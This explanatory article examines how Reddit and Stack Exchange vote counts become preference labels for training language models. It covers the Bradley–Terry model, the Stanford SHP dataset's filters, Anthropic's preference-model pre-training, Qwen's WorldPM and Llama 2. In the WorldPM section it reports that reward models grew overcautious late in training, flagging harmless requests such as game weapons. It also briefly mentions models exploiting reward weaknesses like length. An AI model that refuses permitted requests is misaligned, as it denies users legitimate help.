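# What moral values are learned from forum vote counts used as preference data

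## What is forum vote data, and where do ethical questions appear in it?

Forum vote data records how members of an online forum voted on one another's comments. Some developers of language models use it as evidence of which answers people prefer. Most of it comes from Reddit, a discussion site with more than 120 million daily users, and some comes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The data contains replies that people wrote to real questions, and developers don't need to hire annotators to compare them. Most of the questions are practical, but some ask what a person ought to do. Votes on answers to those questions may teach a model a view of what is right as well as what is helpful.

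### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it is a poor assistant. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the example of a large model that had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name but continued with the governor of Florida and a list of dates. Developers therefore train the model further. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's choices between answers. It suits questions without a checkable solution, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder (Lambert, *Lecture 8*), and many moral questions are also of this kind.

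Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a model writes both responses and a human labeller picks one. In a vote-based dataset, forum members wrote both responses, and the votes determine which one is labelled as preferred.

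Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how much people would prefer that response. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and no difference gives 50%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. A reward therefore has meaning only when compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

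Training adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities fit the labels. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Confident mistakes are therefore penalized more than hesitant ones. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A further penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

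Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without the separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. DPO rests on the same Bradley–Terry formula, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls it the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

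Neither method records the reason behind a choice. Lambert notes that helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all go into one number. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) use the term "reward model" because the model is a target for optimization, and they do not regard it as an accurate picture of human values.

### Voting on Reddit and Stack Exchange

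Reddit consists of subreddits, each a forum on one topic with its own members and rules. A member submits a post, others comment underneath, and any registered user can give a post or comment one upvote or one downvote and change it later. The score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. Twelve upvotes and four downvotes make a score of 8, in the example from *What Is Reddit?*, an article in the journal *Kairos*. (The Stanford dataset discussed below documents the score as that difference plus one, so its figure would be 9.)

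Readers can normally see a comment's score, and the highest-scoring comments appear first unless a reader chooses another order. According to the Pew Research Center, a comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings. People who vote are therefore helping to run the site as well as judging a comment.

Subtracting downvotes from upvotes also removes information about how much voters disagreed. A comment with 50 upvotes and 40 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, though only the first divided its voters. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers said how they would feel about receiving various mixtures of votes. The share of upvotes matched their answers better than the difference between upvotes and downvotes did. Reddit's "controversial" sort order brings up items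 with many votes in both directions, but the Stanford dataset stores only each comment's score, so anyone who trains on it cannot recover the split.

The volunteer moderators who run each subreddit write its rules and remove content that breaks them, so users vote on what remains. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) found removal rates between 16.0% and 41.5% in twelve politically oriented subreddits. The highest rate was in r/changemyview, which matters here because much of its subject matter is moral.

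Voting customs also differ between subreddits. Members of r/unpopularopinion, for example, are supposed to vote by a local rule that differs from usual practice on Reddit. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) found that the site's redesign and mobile app did not display the reminder of that rule, and that people from outside the forum could vote there anyway.

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, each devoted to one subject, with less room for chat. In *Why is voting important*, a help page for the workplace version of its software, Stack Overflow asks users to upvote contributions that show research effort and are useful and clear. Upvotes earn the author reputation, which unlocks privileges on the site. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor to the Stanford dataset, combines data from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

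Ethical questions appear even in the sample record in SHP-2's documentation, which comes from the Stack Exchange site for academics. An anonymous reviewer of a paper asks what to do if its author asks in person, "did you review my paper?" The reviewer does not want to lie, but refusing to answer would reveal the truth. One reply says the reviewer can truthfully say yes if they wish. Another recommends following the example of a physicist who refereed one of Einstein's papers and apparently never told him. The reply recommending silence scored 5 and the other scored 2, so the one recommending silence became the preferred response.

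### Where the ethical questions are

The best-documented vote-based dataset is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky assembled from 18 subreddits. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments. In each pair, the comment labeled as preferred was posted later than the other but scored higher. Four of the subreddits are obvious places to look for moral content.

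| Subreddit | What people bring to it | Pairs | Share of SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview | An opinion, for others to argue against | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| r/legaladvice | A legal problem, often a dispute | 23,287 | 6.0% |
| r/askphilosophy | Questions about philosophy, ethics included | 11,592 | 3.0% |
| r/askhr | Problems with employers and staff | 9,331 | 2.4% |

Together they supply 85,856 pairs, or 22% of the total. This figure includes every pair from these forums, whether or not the question is a moral one. Many threads on r/legaladvice ask only what a statute requires, and a question on r/askphilosophy may be about logic or what to read first. Moral questions surely also occur in forums outside the table, such as r/askacademia or r/askdocs. Still, r/changemyview alone is the fourth-largest source in the dataset, after forums about engineering, cooking and baking.

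The moral content in SHP was unplanned. The dataset draws on subreddits chosen because they had at least 100,000 subscribers, their posts were expected to pose a question or instruction, their members valued responses for being helpful, and their comments had to have "some objectivity" and not rest entirely on personal experience. r/changemyview meets the objectivity requirement only loosely. None of the criteria concerns ethics, and the Stanford documentation describes the label as a record of how helpful one response is relative to another.

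Other collections deliberately cover contested topics. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, thought that SHP kept largely to knowledge-seeking forums, so they built ComPRed to include communities that disagree. It covers 187 subreddits. The 37 on gender and sexuality supply 706,981 of its 1,371,271 training pairs, slightly more than half, and the 63 on politics supply another 242,485. *Cura* (2023) instead used individual votes, from Reddit users who had agreed to make them public, to train a model that curates posts. Its forums included r/Conservative, r/Liberal, r/Feminism, r/MensRights and r/trans. Personal conflicts appear in r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), where people describe a quarrel and commenters give a verdict on who was in the wrong.

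In an invented example of a common kind of contested thread on r/changemyview, a man writes that he owes his father nothing. The father drank, left when the son was nine, and is now ill and asking for help with the rent. The son believes that a parent who abandons his duties to a child is owed none in return, and he asks people to change his mind. One commenter answers that caring for a parent was never a repayment, so the father's failures cannot cancel the duty. Another doesn't address the debt and suggests that he pay the landlord directly for three months, then decide whether he can live with stopping. By the end of the day, her comment has a score of 400 and the one about duty has 90.

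### What a vote can mean

Her comment may have won because readers found it helpful, since it gave the man something he could do on Monday. Or they may have agreed with it, or thought that paying the rent for a while was morally right. These are separate judgments, and one vote can express any of them or a mixture.

The sites' rules favour reading votes as judgments of helpfulness. In its guide to Reddit etiquette, MakeUseOf tells readers to downvote only low-quality or off-topic content, and never to downvote out of mere disagreement. This reading is probably about right for a great many threads. In SHP's own sample thread, a user asks how to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. One commenter proposes an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and the other remarks that raspberry stains fade with time. It is hard to see what moral approval of either reply would mean.

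People do vote on agreement, though, regardless of etiquette. One Reddit user quoted in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* said that they tend to upvote what they agree with and usually downvote what they don't, while trying to stay fairly impartial. Zhao and colleagues collected 439 survey responses on topics such as abortion rights, affirmative action and drone warfare, asking people how likely they were to upvote a view they held themselves. The more strongly people agreed with the view, the more likely they said they were to upvote it, by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of agreement. A view's perceived popularity may also matter. Among the views they held, people said they would probably upvote 83.0% of those they thought were the majority's and 65.4% of those they thought were a minority's, but this gap fell just short of statistical significance after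 controlling for other factors. The responses are stated intentions from members of political forums, so they are suitable evidence about voting on contested questions but reveal little about how people vote on recipes.

In interviews for *Who is Authoritative?* (2012), users of Quora, another question-and-answer site, said they upvoted answers for being well written, for seeming to come from an expert, and for taking a view they agreed with or wanted to promote. *The Language of Approval* (2025) interprets Reddit's score only as a sign of the community's approval, which does not guarantee accuracy or quality.

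The evidence that an upvote means "this is morally right" is less direct and comes mostly from the content of the comments. If a comment makes a moral claim, such as that a son must help his sick father, agreeing with the comment means accepting that claim, so agreement and moral approval are nearly the same in those threads. In other threads they can differ. A reader of r/legaladvice can upvote a correct statement that a landlord may keep a deposit while thinking that the landlord is behaving disgracefully. A model trained on that vote could learn a point of law or some tolerance for the landlord's behavior, because the label doesn't distinguish between them.

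Kumar and colleagues expect the same two comments, under the same post, to be voted on very differently in r/askliberal and r/Conservative. To test whether the community matters, they trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name in the input. Including the name raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5% on the gender forums, from 63.4% to 64.2% on the political ones, and from 66.1% to 66.2% on the science ones. The gains are small, but they are larger on the gender and political forums, where one would expect values to affect votes. Kumar and colleagues also observe that members generally do not give reasons for their votes. A reward model trained on the thread about the father would learn to rate the second comment above the first, but its data would not show whether voters preferred that comment for its advice or its morals.

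## How is a vote count turned into a preference label?

The simplest way to get a preference pair from a forum thread is to label the higher-scoring of two comments as preferred. But early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so a higher score may only reflect a head start. Stanford's SHP dataset therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. That comment had less time to gather votes, so the researchers infer that readers preferred it. They discard pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because exposure could explain its lead.

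The numbered list of conditions in the dataset's documentation reverses the time condition, making the preferred comment the earlier one. The introduction and the field for the time gap (`seconds_difference`) both give the correct rule, which is that the preferred comment was posted later and has the higher score.

### A worked example

Suppose four people answer a post at 0, 30, 60 and 90 minutes, and their comments end up with scores of 40, 120, 15 and 1. Four comments make six possible pairs, but SHP requires every comment to have a score of at least 2, which rules out the three pairs that include the last comment.

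| Posting times (minutes) | Scores | In SHP? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 30 | 40 and 120 | Yes, the later comment is ahead |
| 0 and 60 | 40 and 15 | No, the earlier comment is ahead |
| 30 and 60 | 120 and 15 | No, the earlier comment is ahead |
| 0 and 90 | 40 and 1 | No, for the same reason, and 1 is below the minimum |
| 30 and 90 | 120 and 1 | No, for both reasons |
| 60 and 90 | 15 and 1 | No, for both reasons |

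One pair survives, with the comment that scored 120 preferred to the one that scored 40. Its score ratio, which is the preferred comment's score divided by the other's, is 3. (Anyone who followed the mistaken list would throw this pair out and keep 40 over 15 and 120 over 15.)

The rule discards a lot of information about the thread. The gap between 120 and 15 is the widest among the comments that meet the minimum, and a half-hour head start probably doesn't explain all of it. But the rule can't separate exposure from preference, so it drops the pair, and the comment that scored 15 never appears in the data.

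The rule also means that the first comment in a thread can appear only as the rejected one and the last only as the preferred one, unless two people post in the same second. So the author of a preferred answer could usually have read the rejected answer before writing, and corrected it or borrowed from it. This may tilt the labels slightly toward answers that build on earlier ones, though that is a guess based on the rule, not a measured effect.

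The rule is most convincing when the two comments are nearly simultaneous. In the raspberry thread, the comment about the enzyme scored 340 and the one about stains scored 166. Stanford NLP's record of the pair shows that they were posted two seconds apart, so neither had more than a negligible head start. But if the two people had posted in the opposite order, the pair would not be in SHP. Similarly, in the invented thread about the son and his father, SHP could include the pair with the practical suggestion as the preferred comment only if that suggestion was posted second.

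Using posting times corrects only for the head start that earlier posts get. Stanford lists herding, the tendency to vote in line with the score already shown, as a remaining limitation.

### Which threads and comments qualify

Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit. The Stanford researchers therefore started with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each. This gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They took at most 50 comments from any one post.

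A post had to be text rather than a link, date from before 2023, and have a score of at least 10. The researchers excluded edited posts, adult content, and anything by moderators or deleted users. They used only comments that replied directly to the post, and left out any by the person who wrote it.

These filters are sensible for a dataset about helpfulness, and they probably do little harm for most cooking questions, but they matter more for threads about right and wrong. An opinion on r/changemyview with 300 upvotes and 295 downvotes has a score of 6 by SHP's formula. That is below the minimum for posts, so none of the comments on it can enter the dataset, however good the discussion was. Starting from the most popular posts of all time has a similar effect, so the moral questions in the dataset are ones that forum users were glad to see asked.

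Excluding edited posts has a similar drawback. If the son edits his post to say which argument persuaded him, SHP excludes the whole thread. SHP also includes only top-level comments, not the replies beneath them. If someone rebutted the argument about duty in a reply, a model would be trained on the argument and its score without the objection.

The minimum comment score of 2, which requires more upvotes than downvotes, probably has the largest effect on moral content. The filter removes spam and abuse, but also sincere moral views that slightly more than half of the voters disliked. A comment with 500 upvotes and 510 downvotes has a score of −9, and SHP leaves it out even as a rejected answer. The reward model therefore learns only from pairs in which both answers were approved, one more than the other, and must extrapolate to score answers the community turned down. Similarly, Stanford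 advises against using SHP to reduce harm, because the dataset was not designed to include the toxic content a model would need to learn from.

Among the comments that remain, the net score still doesn't show how divided the voters were. A comment with 300 upvotes and 281 downvotes has the same score, 20, as one with 19 upvotes and no downvotes. SHP records the share of upvotes only for the original post (98% for the raspberry post), so a researcher can't tell whether voters were divided over an answer.

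One popular comment can also count many times. A post with 50 eligible comments could supply 1,225 pairs, although the time rule and the filters make the real number much smaller. If a late comment outscores 30 earlier ones, it is preferred in 30 pairs. On a moral question, those 30 labels would mostly reflect one crowd's liking for one answer, so the number of pairs from r/changemyview overstates how many separate judgments the dataset contains. Stanford warns that a model can easily overfit to such repeated comments and suggests limiting the number of pairs per post.

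### How well models predict the labels

The Stanford group trained two reward models on SHP and helpfulness data from the AI company Anthropic. On held-out pairs, the model with 780 million parameters is 72.0% accurate (Stanford NLP, *SteamSHP-Large*) and the one with 3 billion is 72.8% accurate (Stanford NLP, *SteamSHP-XL*). Both averages include the Anthropic pairs, and guessing would be 50% accurate.

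Unlike the reward model described earlier, each of these models takes a post and two responses together and outputs A or B. To score a single response, a developer replaces the other response with a full stop and uses the probability of the answer A as the score. This lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The models' judgments can be close calls. In the documentation's example, someone received 50 pounds of limes by mistake. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest, and the other is "Lime marmalade lol". The smaller model picks the marmalade and the larger one picks the juice.

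According to Stanford, the accuracy of a model trained on all of SHP ranges from 65% to 80% across subreddits. These are the results for the four forums with the most obvious moral content, with baking for comparison.

| Subreddit | SteamSHP-Large | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|
| r/legaladvice | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| r/askhr | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| r/changemyview | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| r/askphilosophy | 68.4% | 69.1% |
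| r/askbaking | 66.6% | 67.4% |

Disagreement about values may not explain why r/changemyview and r/askphilosophy are below average, since baking is lower still and it is hard to believe that bakers are more morally divided than philosophers. Some of the differences are also noise. On r/asksocialscience, which has only 188 test pairs, the smaller model scores 82.3% and the larger one 73.1%. The table does support the conclusion that votes on r/changemyview follow patterns a model can partly learn from the text. It doesn't show whether those patterns concern morality, tone, length or something else.

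The models' input limit is a further problem for moral questions. Each model reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Stanford NLP recommends shortening the post as much as possible while leaving the responses alone. This hardly matters for a question about limes, but it may remove details that decide a moral dispute. For example, a model might judge answers about a father and son without reading that the father left when his son was nine.

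An accuracy of about 73% is not low for preference data. In *RewardBench*, a test suite for reward models, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note that accuracy on older datasets labelled by hired annotators tops out at 60% to 70% because the annotators disagree. They also tested many models on 1,741 SHP pairs, filtered for wider score gaps to make the better answer easier to identify. SteamSHP-XL got 79.6% right. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, got 66.5% when asked to choose between the comments.

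Seven chat models from the Qwen1.5 family did worse than chance, scoring between 33% and 39%. For models trained with DPO, Lambert and colleagues inferred the preference from how much training had raised or lowered the probability of each comment. By this measure, the Qwen models favoured the comment with the lower Reddit score about two times out of three. This may well reflect a difference in style, since a good forum comment doesn't read much like a chatbot's answer. The test doesn't separate moral questions from others, so it isn't evidence of a difference in values.

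What a model learns from one forum also transfers badly to others. Stanford warns that a model trained on r/askculinary will do poorly on r/askcarguys, although the documentation gives no figure. So there doesn't seem to be a general Reddit preference that a model could learn from cooking forums and apply to ethics. If a model trained on SHP has learned something about how to judge moral answers, it probably learned most of it from forums where people discuss moral questions, especially r/changemyview. Stanford NLP sensibly tells users not to rely on SteamSHP for ethical judgments, but the models' training data still included pairs from r/changemyview.

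### What happens when developers keep only large leads

Stanford suggests training only on pairs with a high score ratio, such as 2 or more, because a large lead is a stronger sign of preference than a narrow one. Both SteamSHP models follow this advice and use at most five pairs per post. On r/askculinary test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, a model trained on this smaller selection was more accurate than one trained on all the data. The researchers saw "no real downsides".

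Work on other data also suggests that a smaller set of clearer labels can be better. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) had a small language model label pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Training a larger model on only the labels the small one was most confident about gave better results than training on the full set of human labels.

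But a filter of this kind doesn't make SHP suitable for every purpose. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on SHP, and another AI model rated all three less helpful than they were before training. The researchers then kept only pairs with a ratio above 2, took one pair per post, and restricted the data to four subreddits, but this did not close the gap. They conclude that the problem is probably the preference signal, not the topics. That may be right, but the filtered responses were still forum comments, and the researchers also name forum style as a likely cause. They applied the three filters together, so the result doesn't show the effect of the ratio filter alone. The four subreddits also did not include r/changemyview.

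None of these tests looked at contested moral questions, where the advice has two effects that are easy to work out from the arithmetic.

Keeping only pairs with a high score ratio removes close contests. Suppose one comment tells a son that he owes his father help and scores 190, and a later one tells him that he owes nothing and scores 210. The ratio is about 1.1, so a developer who applies this filter drops the pair. This seems right if the aim is a clean signal, since the forum didn't clearly prefer either answer, but a near tie between opposed answers is also the best evidence in the scores that the forum was split. Without such pairs, the model trains on questions where one answer won easily and gets little evidence that other questions were close.

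The other effect runs the opposite way, and is less obvious. Suppose the same number of people, $N$, vote on each of two comments, and a share $p$ of the votes on a comment are upvotes. The score is then

$$\text{score} = N(2p - 1) + 1$$

When $p$ is close to one half, the score is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a large ratio. Suppose 1,000 people vote on each comment. If 53% of the votes on one comment are upvotes and 51% on the other, the scores are 61 and 21. The ratio is 2.9, so the pair passes the filter, although both comments divided the voters almost evenly. If the shares are 95% and 80%, the scores are 901 and 601. The ratio is only 1.5, so the pair fails, although the voters' preference was much clearer.

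A high ratio can come from a real consensus or from two controversial comments whose votes nearly cancelled out, so it is not a reliable sign of agreement. The usual training methods make this worse because they use only which comment won, so a lead of two percentage points produces the same label as a much larger one. SHP doesn't include separate upvote and downvote counts for each comment, so nobody can tell from the dataset how often votes nearly cancel out. For a moral question, a safer filter would use those separate counts as well as the total number of votes.

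### SHP-2

The successor dataset, SHP-2, uses the same rule, preferring a response that was posted later than another but scored higher. It has 4.8 million pairs, about twelve times as many as SHP, from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Most of the added forums cover practical subjects such as crochet, hiking and system administration. A few are more likely to raise ethical questions, including the Stack Exchange sites on philosophy, academia and the workplace.

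The conditions for Stack Exchange are looser. A post needs a score of only 5, and an answer can have any score except zero. Negative scores are allowed on the reasoning that, on those sites, they are more likely to mark a mistake than abuse. This partly makes up for SHP's minimum score, since the training data now includes some answers that a community rejected. On an ethical question, though, a negative score may mean that voters thought the answer was immoral or simply disliked it, and the label treats both cases like a factual error. The score ratio also has no plain meaning when one score is negative.

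SHP-2 has even less information about controversy in its Stack Exchange half. For Reddit, it records the share of upvotes on the original post, which gives some indication of controversy, but that field has no data for Stack Exchange.

A few votes can settle a preference label. One example in SHP-2's documentation asks whether an anonymous reviewer should admit to having reviewed a paper. The reply that recommended silence came more than six hours after the other and won by 5 to 2, so three more upvotes for the other reply would have tied them. Yet the score ratio is 2.5, higher than the 2.05 in the raspberry thread, where the scores were 340 and 166. A developer who ranked pairs by score ratio would treat the label on the reviewer question as more certain.

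## Which models have been trained on forum votes, and what did it change?

Anthropic, Meta, Google and Alibaba have all trained models on forum votes, and Meta's Llama 2 is the clearest example of a released chatbot that learned partly from them. In most of the experiments, votes made reward models better at judging answers, especially when developers had few other comparisons to train on. None of the experiments tested which moral views a model picks up from votes. Anthropic's came closest, with five tests about ethics.

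### Anthropic's preference model pre-training

Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so Anthropic looked for a way to train models with fewer of these comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training stage called preference model pre-training. A language model first learned to predict text as usual. In the new stage, it learned from millions of comparisons taken from public websites, and it then learned from a small set made for the task.

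Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs, Reddit 1.1 million and Wikipedia 1.4 million. The Wikipedia pairs come from edits rather than votes, and each compares an apparently vandalized passage with the same passage after an editor restored it. The main results come from a mixture of all three sources, about 70% Stack Exchange and 13% Reddit.

On Stack Exchange, the researchers gave each answer a score of

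$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. (Answers with a negative vote total got −1.) Two answers could form a pair only if their scores differed. An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 and one with 7 scores 3, but answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they don't form a pair. Acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the upvotes. On an ethical question, that gives a lot of weight to one person, though it is the person who has to act on the answer.

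For its Reddit data, Anthropic labeled the comment with more upvotes as the better one. Unlike SHP, it did not consider posting times. In the invented thread about the son and his father, the practical suggestion would be labeled better than the comment about duty even if the suggestion had been posted hours earlier. Earlier posting therefore probably affects Anthropic's Reddit labels more than SHP's.

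The researchers used only subreddits they believed had the best data. Most were about hobbies, science or entertainment, but the list also included r/changemyview, r/relationship_advice and r/philosophy. They left out AITA because it overlaps with one of their ethics tests.

### Did the votes teach ethics?

Askell and colleagues tested the reward models on summaries, commonsense inference, and the five tasks of the ETHICS benchmark. Those tasks are to judge whether an action is morally acceptable, whether a claim about duty is reasonable, whether a claim about fairness is reasonable, whether a character shows a given trait, and which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

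Averaged over all seven tasks, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when they had only 500 training pairs per task. Smaller models didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, also learned most of the individual tasks from fewer examples, but the paper shows the ETHICS gains only in charts, without giving numbers.

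The experiment doesn't show that forum votes taught the model any ethics. Before each ethics test, the model trained on labels from ETHICS, and its score was how often it agreed with other ETHICS labels. The experiment therefore measured how quickly a model learns moral judgments that someone else has supplied, and a model could get faster at this simply by becoming better at comparing texts. Nobody checked which side the model would take on a moral question after training on votes alone.

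Another experiment in the paper makes explanations based on the votes' moral content look weaker. The researchers kept the winning Reddit comments but replaced each losing comment with text from a language model. Neither version of the data was consistently better on the ETHICS tasks, so the model seems to have improved about as much on ethics without learning which of two human comments voters preferred.

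The votes did help somewhat on other tasks. On summaries and commonsense inference, models trained both to predict the winning text and to imitate it did better than models trained only to imitate it. Training only to predict the winner helped when there was little task data, but with more data it did worse than skipping the forum training altogether. Askell and colleagues suspect that without imitation, a model learns trivial features such as length.

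### Why "good" and "bad" worked better than a ranking

The researchers also got better results when they reduced the vote ranking to "good" and "bad" labels. They turned each pair into two comparisons, one teaching the model to match the winner with "good" and the other to match the loser with "bad". When the model then had 500 pairs to learn a task from, pre-training on this binary version gave accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than pre-training on the ranking. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was about 2 points.

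Their explanation is that a model trained on a ranking learns a detailed order that may not suit the next task, so it has to "unlearn" that order first. They tested the idea on 676 made-up symbols in a random order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the original. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the models needed to learn the original, and beyond a certain point they would have done better with no pre-training. Pre-training on symbols simply divided into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order.

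This account is plausible. If later training has to undo a forum's ranking, some of the forum's moral preferences may not survive in the finished model. But the symbols have no meaning, and the researchers didn't check whether any particular judgment survived.

The binary version also changes what a label means. In the thread about the father, the comment about duty scored 90, so most people who voted on it approved of it. But because another comment scored 400, the binary version would label the duty comment "bad", whereas a ranking would record only that voters liked the other comment more. For a moral claim that difference is large, and the binary label describes the vote less fairly even if it improves accuracy on later tasks.

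### WorldPM

Four years later, Alibaba's Qwen team tried the same idea with more data and larger models in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They first collected 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They also trained one on data from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. The table gives each model's accuracy in picking the better of two answers.

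| Test | Stack Exchange | Mathematics site only | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human (people's choices between chatbot answers) | 62.8% | 62.9% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| PPE-Objective (questions with checkable answers) | 62.1% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness, labelled mainly by GPT-4) | 76.7% | 75.0% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) | 84.4% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
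| RM-Bench (chat, code, mathematics and safety) | 72.5% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 60.7% |

Reddit came last on three of the five tests, though it nearly tied with Quora on RM-Bench. On PPE-Human, a model trained on 800,000 Reddit comparisons predicted people's choices between chatbot answers only slightly better than chance.

Votes on mathematics answers can't reflect much moral approval, yet the mathematics column shows that a model trained on them did about as well on these tests as one trained on votes from the whole of Stack Exchange. Scores on these tests must therefore depend mostly on something that good answers on any subject share, perhaps clarity or correctness. This is compatible with Stanford's warning that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on another. Stanford was talking about predicting another forum's votes, which depend on local taste, while Qwen tested judgments of chatbot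 answers.

Qwen chose Stack Exchange for the main experiment and collected about 15 million pairs of answers. The researchers compared answers by score, counting the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. They kept pairs that were only one or two votes apart because these had worked about as well overall as pairs with wide gaps. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters and tracked the loss, or prediction penalty, on each test.

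On tests with planted mistakes or off-topic answers, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, it fell consistently only for the largest model. On the tests the researchers call subjective, the loss soon levelled off or rose, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably helped.

### What the flat results suggest about moral questions

Contested moral questions, like the subjective tests, have no answer key. If the same result holds for them, training on more votes won't bring a model's moral judgments closer to other people's.

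While the subjective results stalled, accuracy at predicting held-out Stack Exchange votes kept improving with more data and larger models. The models were learning the forum's preferences without getting closer to those of the other judges. I would expect the same if a forum had moral views of its own. A model could learn those views thoroughly and still predict other people's views poorly.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the main explanation for the results on the subjective tests. Early in training, the 72-billion-parameter model relied heavily on length. It was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, it relied less on length and did better when voters had preferred the shorter answer. Some of the subjective tests reward long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that stops favouring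 such answers can score lower even if its judgment has improved.

Two tests that use AI judges support this explanation. In each, the reward model chose the best of 256 chatbot answers, and the AI judge assessed that choice. On Arena Hard, where the instructions call for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge picks the best output and tends to favour longer ones, the largest model's results peaked at 600,000 pairs. More votes seem to have helped when the judge favoured the same kind of answer as the forum.

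Style is only part of the explanation. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but extra training data still didn't help. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, a test labelled by trained annotators, where more data hadn't helped either. Wang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they mention emotional and cultural preferences among the factors they couldn't control for.

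None of the subjective tests measures moral values, which is the bigger obstacle to any conclusion about morality. The tests use trained annotators' ratings, GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, and people's choices between chatbot answers. The training data also contains little about morality, since most of Stack Exchange is about programming and mathematics. Qwen dropped Reddit, which also removed r/changemyview and the other forums where moral arguments are common.

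The paper's closest evidence about moral values comes from its safety tests. As training went on, the models got better at recognizing truly harmful requests and then levelled off. Late in training, they became too cautious about requests that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game. This is an odd effect for votes on mostly technical answers to have, and the researchers can only guess at the reason. Still, it is a small sign that votes can change how a model handles questions of harm even when few of the voters were thinking about harm.

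Training on votes first made later training more effective. Qwen fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, with and without the vote stage. With scores adjusted for style, the vote stage raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% on mathematics and from 64.8% to 66.7% on people's choices between chatbot answers. It made little difference on RMB's harmlessness test, raising the score by 0.9 points when the model was fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 and lowering it by 1.1 and 0.5 points with two larger datasets.

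### Which released models used vote data

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) documents the clearest link between forum votes and a widely available chatbot. It lists 2.9 million comparisons for training reward models, and 38% of them came from Stack Exchange (1,038,480) and SHP (74,882). Meta then used the reward models to train Llama 2-Chat.

The 38% is a share of the data Meta had available. The final mixture for the helpfulness reward model used all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the rest, and the paper doesn't give the forums' share. Meta first used the public datasets while it was collecting its own. It kept them because it saw no sign that they made the reward models worse, and thought they might stop the chatbot from exploiting weaknesses in its reward. The helpfulness model correctly predicted 80.0% of SHP's labels, so it had learned something about Reddit votes.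 The paper doesn't compare versions of the chatbot with and without forum data, so it doesn't show whether the votes changed any moral answer.

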